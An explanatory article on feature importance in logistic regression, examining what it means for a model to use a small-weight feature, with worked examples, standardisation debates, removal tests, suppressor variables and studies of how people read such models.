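# Feature importance and small weights: when a logistic regression or other model counts as using a feature

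## Logistic regression, feature importance and four meanings of "used"

Logistic regression is a statistical method for predicting an outcome that has two possible values, such as whether or not a patient has a disease. It takes in one or more features, which are recorded facts about each case (such as age or a blood test result), and returns a probability. Feature importance refers to scores meant to express how much each feature matters. In logistic regression, an obvious score is the size of the feature's weight, the number by which the model multiplies the feature. People disagree about whether a model "uses" a feature that has a small weight, largely because they use the word in several senses.

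### How the model turns features into a probability

The model multiplies each feature by a coefficient, or weight, and adds the results to a constant, the intercept. The sum is the log-odds of the outcome:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability, the x's are the features and the β's are the coefficients. The model converts log-odds z back to a probability with the logistic function, p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1. Suppose a model of exam results has an intercept of −4.1 and a coefficient of 1.5 per hour of study. Two hours of study give log-odds of −1.1 and a 25% chance of passing, while four hours give log-odds of 1.9 and an 87% chance. The curve is steep in the middle and flat at the ends, so the same step in log-odds changes a probability of 50% much more than a probability of 99%.

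One more unit of a feature multiplies the odds, p / (1 − p), by e to the power of the feature's coefficient. *Logistic Regression*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives the example of a model that predicts whether a Chinstrap penguin is female. Flipper length has a coefficient of −0.16, so each extra millimetre multiplies the odds by 0.85. Measuring the flippers in centimetres would change the coefficient to −1.6 but leave every prediction the same. A ranking by raw coefficients therefore depends on the choice of units, so analysts who want to rank features usually rescale each one first to have a standard deviation of one. The coefficients of the rescaled features are called standardised coefficients.

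Fitting the model means finding the coefficients that make the observed outcomes most probable. This is the same as minimising the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, averaged over the cases. A fitted coefficient is almost never exactly zero, because in a finite sample even an irrelevant feature correlates slightly with the outcome by chance.

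Analysts often add a penalty on large coefficients to the loss. The L1 penalty grows with the sum of their absolute values and the L2 penalty with the sum of their squares. Tibshirani (1996), who proposed the L1 version for linear regression as the "lasso", pointed out that it shrinks some coefficients and sets others to zero, while ridge regression, the L2 version, only shrinks them. In a linear regression whose features are uncorrelated and on one scale, for example, the L1 penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the size of each coefficient, stopping at zero, so small coefficients become exactly zero. The L2 penalty instead divides each coefficient by a fixed factor, which can't turn a nonzero coefficient into zero.

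*L1 Penalty and Sparsity in Logistic Regression*, an example from the popular software library scikit-learn, compares L1 and L2 models that tell images of the digits 0 to 4 from images of 5 to 9, with the 64 pixels as features. At the strongest penalty, the L1 model has 54 coefficients at zero and an accuracy of 0.86 on its training images. The L2 model has three at zero, probably for pixels with the same shade in every image, and an accuracy of 0.89. The milder settings make it harder to judge use from the weights. When the L1 penalty goes from the weakest setting to the middle one, the number of zeros rises from 3 to 17, but the accuracy stays at 0.90. Whether some pixels have a nonzero weight therefore depends on the analyst's choice of penalty, and the analyst can't use accuracy to two decimals to choose between the two settings.

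### A coefficient of 0.04

In *Example*, Molnar fits a logistic regression that predicts cervical cancer from risk factors. The number of diagnosed sexually transmitted diseases has a coefficient of 0.82, so each additional one multiplies the odds of cancer by 2.27. The number of pregnancies has a coefficient of 0.04, so each additional one multiplies the odds by 1.04. The standard error of the pregnancy coefficient (the typical size of the sampling error in the estimate) is 0.10.

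Two readers can both read the table correctly and still disagree about whether this model uses the number of pregnancies. One could say it clearly does, because two patients who differ only in that number get different probabilities. The other could doubt it, because a 4% change in the odds is very small and the standard error is so large that the true coefficient might well be zero or negative.

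The question matters in practice because people judge importance from such tables. *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction* (2026), a review of machine-learning models for surgical patients, says that reading coefficients or odds ratios directly is the standard approach for linear models, and warns that a coefficient with a wide confidence interval can mislead. In a user study by Dervovic, Lecue and colleagues, skilled participants could not reliably reproduce the output of small logistic regressions even with the coefficients in front of them.

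### Four things "used" can mean

A person who says that a model uses a feature may mean any of the following:

1. Changing the feature can change the output at all.
2. Changing the feature moves the output by more than some stated threshold.
3. Losing the feature makes the predictions worse.
4. The feature carries information about the outcome.

*Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) gives an exact definition of any influence at all, for checking whether programs that make decisions about people use facts such as pregnancy. An input is influential if two of its values, a and b, can give different outputs while the other inputs y stay the same: f(a, y) ≠ f(b, y). A feature influences the probability from a logistic regression in this sense exactly when its coefficient is not zero. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*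 (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023), which comes from research on explaining models, gives the same rule that the features influencing a linear model's decisions are those with nonzero coefficients.

Anyone can apply this rule by reading the formula, without data or a cut-off, and it suits a law or contract that forbids the use of a feature outright. Some explanation methods build it in. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list it among the properties that a method may satisfy under the name "sensitivity", which requires that a feature that changes the prediction receive a nonzero score. However, the rule counts even a feature with a weight of one billionth as used. Under an L2 penalty it counts nearly every supplied feature, so the answer "yes" is almost uninformative. Datta and colleagues criticize their own definition on related grounds, because a single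 input is enough to satisfy it, however improbable that input is.

Wilming and colleagues also add a qualifier in brackets after "non-zero". It is printed as "not significantly different from zero", but they presumably meant the reverse, "significantly different from zero". Even when corrected, the qualifier changes the definition considerably, and it is the wrong test, because significance is evidence about a relationship in the population and doesn't describe what a formula does. The pregnancy coefficient, 0.04 with a standard error of 0.10, would fail any ordinary significance test, so the model would not count as using the number of pregnancies, although that number shifts every patient's probability. If another team obtained exactly the same coefficients from a sample a hundred times as large, the standard error would be about 0.01 and the coefficient would pass. The two models would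 then differ in what they "use", even though they compute identical probabilities.

A better fix is to require a minimum influence. Datta and colleagues measure how likely the decision is to change when a random other person's value replaces the original, and they count the influence only if that likelihood exceeds a chosen number δ. This is closer to ordinary speech, in which a negligible dependence hardly counts as use. But someone has to choose δ, as well as the scale and the size of the change. For a patient with zero on every feature in the cervical cancer model, one pregnancy raises the probability from 5.2% to 5.4%, and five raise it to 6.2%. A threshold of one percentage point excludes the feature in the first comparison and includes it in the second. Thresholds can also change for reasons unrelated to the subject. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) describes a cut-off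 in genetics below which researchers ignore the effect of one gene on another. The cut-off depends on the statistical power of the experiment, so a larger experiment can make an irrelevant link count as relevant without any change in the biology.

People who build models for prediction tend to think in terms of accuracy. Penn State's course notes *Regression Shrinkage Methods* credit the statistician Leo Breiman with the view that a variable is important if dropping it seriously affects prediction accuracy. This view defines use by the model's purpose, which is prediction. In *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) imagine a doctor who wants to know whether measuring a biomarker is strictly necessary for the best predictions, and accuracy is the right test for that doctor.

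Accuracy can be a misleading test of what a model does, though. A model may put a large weight on a feature that is pure noise. Deleting the feature would improve predictions on new cases, so by this standard the model was not using it, even though it changed the outputs. The test can also suggest that neither of two features matters when both carry the same information, because a model refitted without one of them loses no accuracy. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) deliberately accept part of this consequence in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, arguing that importance should be zero exactly when a feature adds no information beyond what the other features contain. When features overlap only partly, as the number of rooms and the floor area do in a model of house prices, they think that whether to mark both down depends on the analyst's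 goal.

Scientists often fit a model to learn about a disease rather than to diagnose patients, and they care most about information. Wilming and colleagues hold that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically dependent on the outcome. They worry that readers will assume a brain region highlighted by an explanation method is a correlate or cause of the illness. The region may be neither, because a model can give weight to a suppressor variable, which is unrelated to the outcome but helps by cancelling noise in another feature.

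However, a model may not use a feature even if the feature is informative. In an example from Ewald and colleagues, the outcome equals one feature, and a second feature is a noisy copy of the first. The copy is informative, but a model that uses the original doesn't need it. They also give the opposite case, in which the outcome is 1 exactly when two coin flips differ. Neither flip is informative alone, but together they determine the outcome, so a perfect model has to use both. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, make a similar distinction for language models. Researchers train small classifiers, known as probes, to detect a concept in a model's internal states, but even a perfectly accurate probe does not show that the model uses the concept to produce its output.

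Several of these meanings agree in an idealised case, which may be why people slide between them so easily. Suppose the true probability of the outcome is the logistic function of some score, and no feature is an exact function of the others. Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that a feature is then absent from the score exactly when it adds no information about the outcome to what the remaining features provide. A logistic regression with the right form and the true coefficients would therefore give a feature a nonzero weight exactly when it carried information the others lacked. In practice, coefficients are estimated from finite samples, often with a penalty, and the formula may be wrong. In the coin-flip example, an ordinary logistic regression would give both flips a coefficient of zero, because no weighted sum of two flips can express that they differ. Raskutti and colleagues think the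 scientific question has to determine the definition, so they do not look for a universally correct one. They also think analysts should swap methods or benchmark them against each other only when the methods target the same definition.

### Faithfulness with a tolerance

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model does. Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs say that most of the literature defines faithfulness about that loosely, and they offer a stricter definition based on interventions. An intervention is a deliberate change to the model's input or internal state, such as masking a word. Under their definition, importance scores are faithful for a particular model, family of interventions and tolerance ξ if they predict in advance the effect of every intervention in the family to within ξ. Training must also have prepared the model for these kinds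 of interventions, since otherwise the observed effect reflects how the model behaves on inputs unlike those it was trained on.

In logistic regression, the full list of coefficients meets the first requirement with a tolerance of zero on the log-odds scale, because changing a feature by d changes the log-odds by exactly d times its coefficient. An explanation of the cervical cancer model that leaves out the number of pregnancies predicts that this feature has no effect. If the family contains only changes of one pregnancy, the error is 0.04, so the explanation is faithful at a tolerance of 0.1 but not at 0.01. If the family also contains changes of five pregnancies, the error reaches 0.20 and the explanation is unfaithful at 0.1 too. The tolerance therefore acts as a threshold for "used", and a claim of faithfulness doesn't specify which small weights an explanation can leave out unless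 it includes the tolerance and the permitted changes.

### Removing a feature and measuring what changes

The most common intervention is to remove a feature. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, showed that 26 explanation methods simulate the removal of features and measure the result, an approach they connect with John Stuart Mill's method of difference. To test what an existing model depends on, the analyst blanks or shuffles the feature and leaves the trained model unchanged. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) contains a simple version for logistic regression, which deletes one feature's contribution to the sum, keeps all the other coefficients, and records the rise in log loss. To test whether a model of that kind needs the feature, the analyst deletes it from the data and fits a new model, which can compensate using the remaining features.

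Blanking a feature requires a value that stands for "absent", and zero is often a bad choice. In the penguin model, a bird in the lightest weight class with a flipper length, bill length and bill depth of zero has odds of about 4 × 10⁴¹ to 1 of being female. Shuffling keeps each value realistic, though it can create combinations that never occur.

The two forms can disagree completely. Ewald and colleagues construct a model with two identical features, x₁ and x₂, that are unrelated to the outcome. The model predicts x₁ − x₂, which is always zero, and its mean squared error is 1. Shuffling x₁ breaks the cancellation and raises the error to 3, so the fixed model relies heavily on x₁. A new model fitted without x₁ can predict zero every time, and its error is also 1.

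*Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (2024) cites such results as a reason to prefer retraining when the goal is to learn about the world, because removing any feature in a fixed model's formula will always make the model look worse. That claim is true of a logistic regression without a penalty on its training data, where the fitted coefficients minimise the loss and deleting a nonzero one can only raise it. On new data, however, deleting a small coefficient that the model picked up from noise can lower the loss.

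## A small coefficient worked through by hand

With only two features, anyone can calculate what a small coefficient does. Take the model

log-odds = 2·x₁ + 0.1·x₂

where x₁ and x₂ are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that the outcomes follow the model's own probabilities, so that 70% of the cases with a predicted probability of 70% turn out positive. The formula is then correct, both features carry information about the outcome, and they share a scale. If the model predicts "yes" whenever the probability exceeds 50%, it is right in about 77.8% of cases, and no other model could do better with these two features.

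### One standard deviation of x₂

Raising x₂ by one standard deviation multiplies the odds by e^0.1, or 1.105. This raises the probability from 0.500 to 0.525 for a case at the decision boundary, and from 0.950 to 0.955 for a more confident prediction, less than a fifth of the first change. The second change is smaller because a small step in log-odds changes the probability by about p(1 − p) times the step, and p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 to 0.0475 at 0.95.

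The average of p(1 − p) over this population is about 0.151, so a one-standard-deviation change in x₂ shifts the predicted probability by about 1.5 percentage points on average. Gelman and Pardoe, who call averages like this "average predictive comparisons", found them a helpful supplement to coefficients. But an average hides the difference between the case at the boundary and the case near the top.

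### Setting x₂ to its mean

We remove x₂ from the fixed model by setting it to its mean of 0 for every case. The reduced model predicts "yes" when x₁ is above 0, while the full model does so when x₁ is above −0.05·x₂. On a plot of x₁ against x₂, the boundaries of these rules are two straight lines through the origin. The angle between them is arctan(0.05), about 0.05 radians or 2.9 degrees.

The rules disagree only in the two narrow wedges between the lines. Because the features are independent standard normals, the cloud of cases is round, and each wedge contains a share of the cases equal to its angle divided by a full turn of 2π. The share of decisions that flip is therefore

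2 · arctan(0.05) / 2π = arctan(0.05) / π ≈ 0.0159

or about 15,900 in a million.

Accuracy falls much less. For a given value of x₂, the decision flips if x₁ lies in a strip of width 0.05·|x₂| next to zero. The density of the normal distribution there is about 0.4, so the chance of a flip is about 0.02·|x₂|. Inside the strip, the full model's log-odds range in size from 0 to 0.1·|x₂|, with an average of 0.05·|x₂|. Close to even odds, the probability differs from one half by a quarter of the log-odds. The full model is therefore right with a probability of about 0.5 + 0.0125·|x₂|, and the reduced model, which gives the opposite answer, with a probability of about 0.5 − 0.0125·|x₂|. The expected loss is the chance of a flip times the difference between these two:

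0.02·|x₂| × 0.025·|x₂| = 0.0005·x₂²

The average of x₂² is 1, so accuracy falls by about 0.0005, or 0.05 percentage points. Among the 15,900 flipped decisions in a million cases, the full model gets about 8,200 right and the reduced model about 7,700. Both outcomes were almost equally likely in the flipped cases, so the extra information in x₂ helped only slightly.

The same calculation for x₁ shows how much the comparison between the features depends on the measure:

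| Measure | x₁ | x₂ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 2 | 0.1 | 20 |
| Decisions flipped by setting the feature to its mean | 48.4% | 1.6% | 30 |
| Accuracy lost, in percentage points | 26.6 | 0.05 | about 530 |

All three measures rank x₁ first, but the size of its lead over x₂ varies widely between them. For small coefficients, the number of flips grows in proportion to the coefficient, while the loss of accuracy grows with its square, because a larger coefficient flips more decisions, including cases that were further from even odds. Doubling the coefficient of x₂ to 0.2 would double the flips and quadruple the loss.

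### Why "no measurable drop" doesn't mean "not used"

An analyst with only a sample also has to separate these effects from chance. If a feature has a standard deviation of one and is unrelated to the other feature, the standard error of its coefficient is about 1/√(0.151·n), where n is the number of cases and 0.151 is the average of p(1 − p). With about 2,500 cases, a coefficient of 0.1 is 1.96 standard errors from zero, the usual 5% threshold.

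Detecting the accuracy drop takes far more data. Only the flipped cases distinguish the two models, and the full model is right on just over half of them. In n test cases, its expected gain is about 0.0005·n correct answers, with a standard deviation of about √(0.0159·n). The expected gain reaches 1.96 standard deviations at roughly 250,000 cases. At either sample size, the analyst has only an even chance of passing the threshold, and an 80% chance takes about twice as many cases. Testing the two models on separate samples would take more than five million cases in each.

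Suppose the analyst has 10,000 test cases. Removing x₂ flips about 159 decisions, and the full model should be right on about five more of them than the reduced model, give or take 13. In roughly one test set in three, removing x₂ would appear to improve accuracy. The analyst could truthfully report "no measurable drop" even though x₂ changed the model's answer for about 159 people.

Accuracy is part of the problem because it records only which side of 50% a prediction falls on. Log loss uses the probability itself. Removing x₂ raises log loss by about 0.0008, and about 10,000 test cases would be enough to detect that rise if the models with and without x₂ were scored on the same cases.

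Almost any nonzero coefficient becomes significant in a large enough sample, so treating a significant coefficient as an important one is the opposite mistake. If the coefficient were 0.01 instead of 0.1, it would be nearly four standard errors from zero with a million cases, but setting that feature to its mean would reduce the number of correct decisions by only about five in a million. *The Importance of Variable Importance* (2022) uses the word "oomph" for the size of a variable's contribution, as opposed to the strength of the evidence for it. The paper proposes that importance scores replace or supplement p-values, as long as analysts also report the scores' confidence intervals.

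### Units, and the case for standardising

The coefficients 2 and 0.1 are comparable only because x₁ and x₂ have the same standard deviation. Suppose a lender's model of default has a coefficient of −0.00004 per dollar of income and a coefficient of 0.3 for a yes-or-no feature. If incomes in the data have a standard deviation of $30,000, the standardised coefficient for income is −1.2, and an increase of one standard deviation in income multiplies the odds of default by 0.30. The yes-or-no feature has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so its standardised coefficient is at most 0.15. Ranking the features by the size of their raw coefficients would put them in the wrong order for this population.

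Gelman (2007), in *Scaling regression inputs by dividing by two standard deviations*, argues that people will compare the coefficients in a regression table anyway, so inputs should be standardised by default to make the comparison less misleading. One example is a logistic regression that predicts rodents in New York apartments. On the raw scale, the number of physical defects in the apartment has a coefficient of 0.49, slightly below the 0.51 for Hispanic residents. After rescaling, the coefficient for defects is 1.47, while the one for Hispanic residents is still 0.51.

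Gelman divides numeric features by two standard deviations to make them roughly comparable to unscaled yes-or-no features. If half the cases are "yes", the standard deviation is 0.5, so going from "no" to "yes" is a change of two standard deviations. The match is poor when "yes" is rare, since two standard deviations of a 90/10 split are only 0.6. In the two-feature model, Gelman's rule would change the coefficients to 4 and 0.2 but keep their order.

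Reyero Lobo and colleagues also treat the size of the coefficient as a natural importance measure for logistic regression, assuming the features are standardised. A further variant rescales the outcome as well as the features. Log-odds can't be observed directly, so a continuous quantity is assumed to lie behind the yes-or-no outcome, and each coefficient is divided by that quantity's standard deviation. The University of Notre Dame's *Standardized Coefficients in Logistic Regression* gives the example of a model of who gets an A in a course, in which the coefficient for grade point average goes from 2.826 to 0.491. The extra step divides every coefficient by the same number, so it doesn't change their ranking.

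### The case against standardising

The main objection is that a standardised coefficient combines a feature's effect with how much the feature varies in the sample. Goldstein-Greenwood (2023), in the University of Virginia Library's *The Shortcomings of Standardized Regression Coefficients*, simulated two populations in which one unit of x raises the outcome by exactly 2. The standard deviation of x was 5 in one population and 9 in the other, so multiplying the effect by the standard deviation gives coefficients of about 10 and 18 for the same relationship. In a second simulation, one population had a true effect of 1 and a standard deviation of 9, and the other had a true effect of 2 and a standard deviation of 4. Standardising made the weaker effect look stronger, and larger samples would not correct this.

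The problem also arises in published logistic regressions. Goldstein-Greenwood cites Greenland and colleagues, who compared two studies of cholesterol and heart disease. One included only people aged 40 to 59, while most participants in the other were 60 to 75. Because cholesterol is related to age, its spread probably differed between the groups, so standardising would make the coefficients harder to compare.

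This objection is decisive when comparing effects between studies, but it is weaker when asking what one model does in one population. If everyone in a lender's market had nearly the same income, income could explain hardly any of the differences between their predictions, however large the coefficient per dollar, so a score for its influence in that market should be low. Such a score depends on the population as well as the formula. If the same lender moved to a market with half the spread of incomes, the standardised coefficient would fall from −1.2 to −0.6 with no change to the model.

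Gelman lists a subtler objection from the statistician Johan Bring. A coefficient describes a change in one feature while the others stay fixed, but the usual standard deviation describes how much the feature varies when the others vary too. If two features have a correlation of 0.9, among cases with the same value of one, the other has only about 44% of its usual standard deviation. Standardising by the usual standard deviation therefore describes a change that seldom happens while the other features stay fixed. Gelman accepts that rescaling doesn't solve this problem or the general problem of comparing importance, and recommends showing the standardised coefficients alongside the original ones.

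### Ranking by t-statistic

The t-statistic, the coefficient divided by its standard error, is an alternative score that doesn't depend on the choice of units. Measuring income in thousands of dollars multiplies the coefficient and the standard error by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. According to *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy, 2018), analysts commonly rank features in linear regression by the absolute value of the t-statistic, and the idea extends to models such as logistic regression.

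The t-statistic also addresses Bring's objection. The University of Houston's *Which variables have the biggest effect?* gives a theorem, based on Bring's work, that in a linear regression, ranking features by t-statistic gives the same order as standardising each coefficient by the variation its feature has left once the others are fixed. A feature that overlaps heavily with others has little variation left and a large standard error, and both lower its rank.

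The theorem does not hold exactly for logistic regression. The features in the two-feature model don't overlap, yet with 10,000 cases the t-statistics are about 49 and 3.9, a ratio of 13 instead of 20. Cases with an extreme x₁ have probabilities near 0 or 1, so they add little information to the fit. Those cases would otherwise do the most to make the estimate of x₁'s coefficient precise, so its standard error is larger than that of x₂. The t-statistic also grows with the square root of the sample size, so it doesn't measure a feature's absolute influence.

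Greenwell and colleagues point out that the t-statistic is less useful when a feature appears in several terms, such as age and age squared, because each term has its own t-statistic. They suggest averaging the model's prediction at each value of the feature and measuring how much this average varies. For an ordinary logistic regression on the log-odds scale, this measure is essentially the standardised coefficient.

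*High-dimensional regression and variable selection using CAR scores* (2010) looks for scores that divide the explained variance of a linear regression among the features, and criticises two candidates, the squared standardised coefficient and the t-statistic. The squared coefficients do not add up to the explained variance when features are correlated. The t-statistic does not reduce to each feature's own correlation with the outcome, even when features are uncorrelated. This second problem affects the sizes of the scores but not their order, so it matters less to someone who only wants a ranking.

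### Log-odds or probability

A ranking can also depend on whether the analyst measures effects in log-odds or in probability. *Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences* (2026) uses a logistic regression to study what makes financial questions hard for language models, and each extra reasoning step has a coefficient of 0.332. One extra step would raise the chance of a correct answer from 50% to 58%, but from 95% only to about 96.4%.

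For very small changes, the features rank in the same order on the probability scale as on the log-odds scale. Each coefficient is multiplied by the same p(1 − p), both for a single case and on average, so x₁ has 20 times the effect of x₂ on either scale. Larger changes can reverse the order if they go in opposite directions. At a probability of 0.95, for example, a feature that adds 1.5 to the log-odds raises the probability by 3.8 percentage points, to 0.988, while a feature that subtracts 1.0 lowers it by 7.5 points, to 0.875. The feature with the smaller coefficient moves the probability about twice as far because there is more room below 0.95 than above it.

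A rare feature with a huge effect can also produce a reversal. SHAP is a software library that divides the difference between one prediction and the average prediction among the features. Its documentation page *How a squashing function can effect feature importance* uses an invented model in which feature A adds 1 to the log-odds when it is above 0, and feature B adds 100 when it is above 1.5, which happens in about 6% of cases. For a case where both are 0, A scores −0.5 and B scores −6.0 in log-odds, but in probability A scores −0.113 and B scores −0.027. The probability can't rise above 1, so most of the 100 units have no further effect. B's rare addition of at most 0.5 to the probability therefore matters less than A's common addition of about 0.2.

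Users of SHAP choose the scale. Log-odds suit someone who cares about the strength of evidence, including the evidence needed to get from 98% to 99.99%, while probability suits someone who thinks that change matters much less than one from 50% to 60%. Patients and loan applicants usually see a probability, so they may not learn what they want to know from a ranking in log-odds.

### How well people read logistic models

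*Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues, IJCAI 2024) opens with two people, Alice and Bob, whose risks are 10% and 25%. Both learn that a feature has a coefficient of 1.61, which means that a one-unit increase multiplies the odds by five. That increase would raise Alice's risk to 36% and Bob's to 62.5%. Only Bob would cross the 50% threshold for high risk, and neither could easily see this from the coefficient.

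The study compared small logistic regressions with simplified versions that replace the S-shaped curve with a straight line that stops at 0 and 1, so a coefficient can be read directly as a change in probability. Each model had two features. Participants saw the coefficients, a starting input and its output, and then a change to one feature. They had to say whether the output would rise or fall, and whether it would change by about 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. They could also answer "don't know". They did six tasks after three training examples, and were not told what kind of model either one was.

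Dervovic and colleagues invited 101 AI researchers and practitioners at their own company, JP Morgan. 46 responded, and the analysis covers the 36 who completed the training and answered enough of the questions. They did slightly better with the simplified models on the direction of the change, by 3 to 16 percentage points (the 95% confidence interval). The advantage on its size was 23 to 50 points. With the logistic models, participants most often answered "don't know" about size, and they gave more wrong answers than correct ones. Only one participant chose the logistic models as the easiest to use, and the most common answer was "neither".

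The result is good evidence that even specialists struggle to turn coefficients into changes of probability by intuition. It is weaker evidence about feature importance, because the participants didn't have to rank the features or judge whether the model used them. They were also volunteers from one firm. The questionnaire, reproduced in the longer version of *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, encouraged them to use intuition but allowed calculators.

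The proposed remedy makes the small coefficient on x₂ easier to read, but it also removes some of x₂'s influence. In the two-feature model, the straight-line version would give x₂ an effect of 0.019 per standard deviation through the middle of the range. It also rounds every probability above about 93% up to 1, so a small change in x₂ would have no effect on the case at 0.950.

Later studies tested members of the public, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues recruited 200 people in Britain. They showed 101 of them explanations of a logistic regression that predicts disease risk from seven features, and showed the other 99 explanations of a decision tree. One explanation was a bar chart of feature importance, which for the logistic regression showed the absolute values of the coefficients. Across both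 groups, 68% correctly judged a statement about what the chart showed, such as which feature was most important. When shown the model itself, 50% did so. The logistic regression was shown as an equation and a table of coefficients, and the decision tree as a tree.

Participants also judged statements that they could not confirm or refute from the explanation, such as that raising a person's BMI and insulin would raise the predicted risk. The correct answer was "cannot infer", because the bars show only absolute values, not the direction of an effect. Fewer than 39% got this right for the importance chart, and those who got such questions wrong were more confident than those who got them right.

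In a follow-up study that used a neural network, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026, *Explanation Navigator*) interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning. All nine correctly read a chart of SHAP scores as a ranking, but four also thought the scores showed which way to change a feature. One reasoned that features with negative scores must have low values and should be increased. That inference can fail even in a logistic regression, where a negative score can come from a positive coefficient and a below-average value, or from a negative coefficient and an above-average value.

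The same nine people also saw curves of how the output responds to each feature, and all of them ranked the features by the curves' steepness or shape. The researchers count this as a misreading because the question was how much each feature had contributed to the current score. Steepness does describe influence, but it depends on the axis units, as a raw coefficient does. Showing participants all the explanations side by side did not reliably correct their mistakes. In another experiment, with 316 people, a chatbot that explained what a chart could not show, and then offered one that could, made participants significantly better at recognising unsupported conclusions.

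## A feature with a large weight and no relation to the outcome

In the two-feature model, both features carried information about the outcome, and the more informative one had the larger coefficient. But a model can also give a large coefficient to a feature that carries no such information. Suppose that

x₁ = s + d
x₂ = d

where the signal s and the noise d are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution. The outcome is "yes" whenever s is above 0. Because x₁ − x₂ equals s, a model with coefficients of 1 and −1 is right every time. (Without a penalty, a logistic regression would keep enlarging both coefficients to push its probabilities closer to 0 and 1, but their ratio would stay the same.)

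The two features have coefficients of equal size, so they tie in a ranking by coefficient size. Standardising changes little, since x₁ has a standard deviation of √2, which makes the standardised coefficients 1.41 and −1. Yet x₂ is independent of the outcome, so x₂ alone predicts it no better than a coin toss. x₂ is a suppressor variable, which helps the model only by cancelling the noise in x₁.

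Wilming and colleagues describe a medical example in which a physiological marker would identify a disease perfectly if its baseline didn't differ between men and women. The disease is equally common in both sexes. A model diagnoses it more accurately by subtracting the baseline for the patient's sex, so the model gives sex a nonzero weight. A clinician who sees that weight may wrongly conclude that sex is related to the disease.

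### What removal tests find

Setting x₂ to its mean of 0 leaves a model that predicts "yes" when s + d is above 0. On a plot of s against d, this model's boundary crosses the true boundary, s = 0, at 45 degrees. The decisions change in the two wedges between the boundaries, which cover 90 of the 360 degrees, so accuracy falls to 75%. Retraining doesn't help, because the sign of x₁ is already the best guess from x₁ alone.

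Shuffling x₂ lowers accuracy more, to 69.6%, because the model then subtracts the noise of a different case while the original noise remains in x₁.

| Measure | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 1 | −1 |
| Standardised coefficient | 1.41 | −1 |
| Accuracy lost by removal, with or without retraining (percentage points) | 50 | 25 |
| Accuracy lost by shuffling (percentage points) | 50 | 30.4 |
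| Accuracy of the best model with this feature alone | 75% | 50% |

The removal tests rank x₁ well above x₂, but both they and the coefficients indicate that the model depends on x₂. Only the last row, which measures each feature's association with the outcome, shows no importance for x₂.

### Multiplying the weights by the feature covariance

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues proposed a correction for such cases in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014). A classifier estimates the underlying signal from measurements. The correction turns the fitted classifier into a forward model, which describes how the signal appears in each measurement.

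Write the model's output as ŝ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and approximate each feature as a multiple of that output plus a remainder, xⱼ = aⱼŝ + eⱼ. By least squares, the best multiple is the covariance of the feature with the output, divided by the variance of the output. The output is itself a weighted sum of the features, so the covariances follow from multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the features, Σ:

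a = Σw / Var(ŝ)

In the example, x₁ has a variance of 2, x₂ has a variance of 1 and their covariance is 1. The output equals s, which has a variance of 1. The corrected scores, called the activation pattern, are therefore

a₁ = 2·1 + 1·(−1) = 1
a₂ = 1·1 + 1·(−1) = 0

The pattern measures how much higher a feature is, on average, when the model's output is one unit higher. If the model predicts well, this shows where the signal appears in the data. The 2014 paper gives the example of a surgeon who needs to know where a cognitive function originates before deciding where to remove brain tissue. Relying on a sensor that records only noise would be dangerous. *Interpretability of Multivariate Brain Maps in Linear Brain Decoding* (Kia, Vega Pons and colleagues, 2017) describes the aim in a brain–computer interface as maximum predictive power, so someone building one should keep the noise sensor.

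The pattern does not show which features the model uses. If two features each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, a model with coefficients of 1 and 0 has the pattern (1, 0.9). The second feature gets a high score even though the model does not use it. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* applied the correction to identify the cortical areas that contributed to the classifiers' decisions, but an area can have a high pattern score without contributing to any decision.

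Kia and colleagues consider the correction theoretically sound but point out that the covariance matrix is hard to estimate from the small samples typical of brain imaging.

### Experiments with a known answer

Wilming and colleagues tested whether common explanation methods would give suppressors a low score. They generated 8 × 8-pixel images in two classes. A signal whose sign depends on the class fills one patch in the upper left and another in the lower left. A distractor unrelated to the class fills the upper left and the upper right, and correlated random noise affects every pixel. The right half therefore carries no information about the class, but a model can use the upper right to remove the distractor from the upper left, just as it can use x₂ to correct x₁.

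At each of five signal strengths they generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images, fitted logistic regressions to 800 of the images and checked them on the other 200. Accuracy rose from chance when there was no signal to almost 100% at the highest strength. They then compared the weights with the scores from a range of explanation methods:

- two versions of shuffling, one that counts errors and one that measures the loss;
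- SHAP, and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around a single prediction;
- Anchors, which looks for a small set of features that is enough to keep a prediction the same;
- layer-wise relevance propagation and deep Taylor decomposition, which pass a score backwards through a neural network (here a single-layer one, equivalent to a logistic regression);
- the activation pattern and three related methods, as well as simple correlation.

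The main measure was the chance that a randomly chosen signal pixel scores higher than a randomly chosen pixel without signal, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. LIME and both versions of shuffling levelled off at about 0.6. The activation pattern and related methods came close to 1 at the highest signal strength. SHAP and the two backward-passing methods fell in between, while Anchors did poorly. In one dataset shown in the paper, shuffling gave much more importance to the upper right, which contains only the distractor, than to the lower left, which contains only signal. A stricter measure of the top-scoring pixels, with little penalty for missing signal pixels, ranked the methods similarly.

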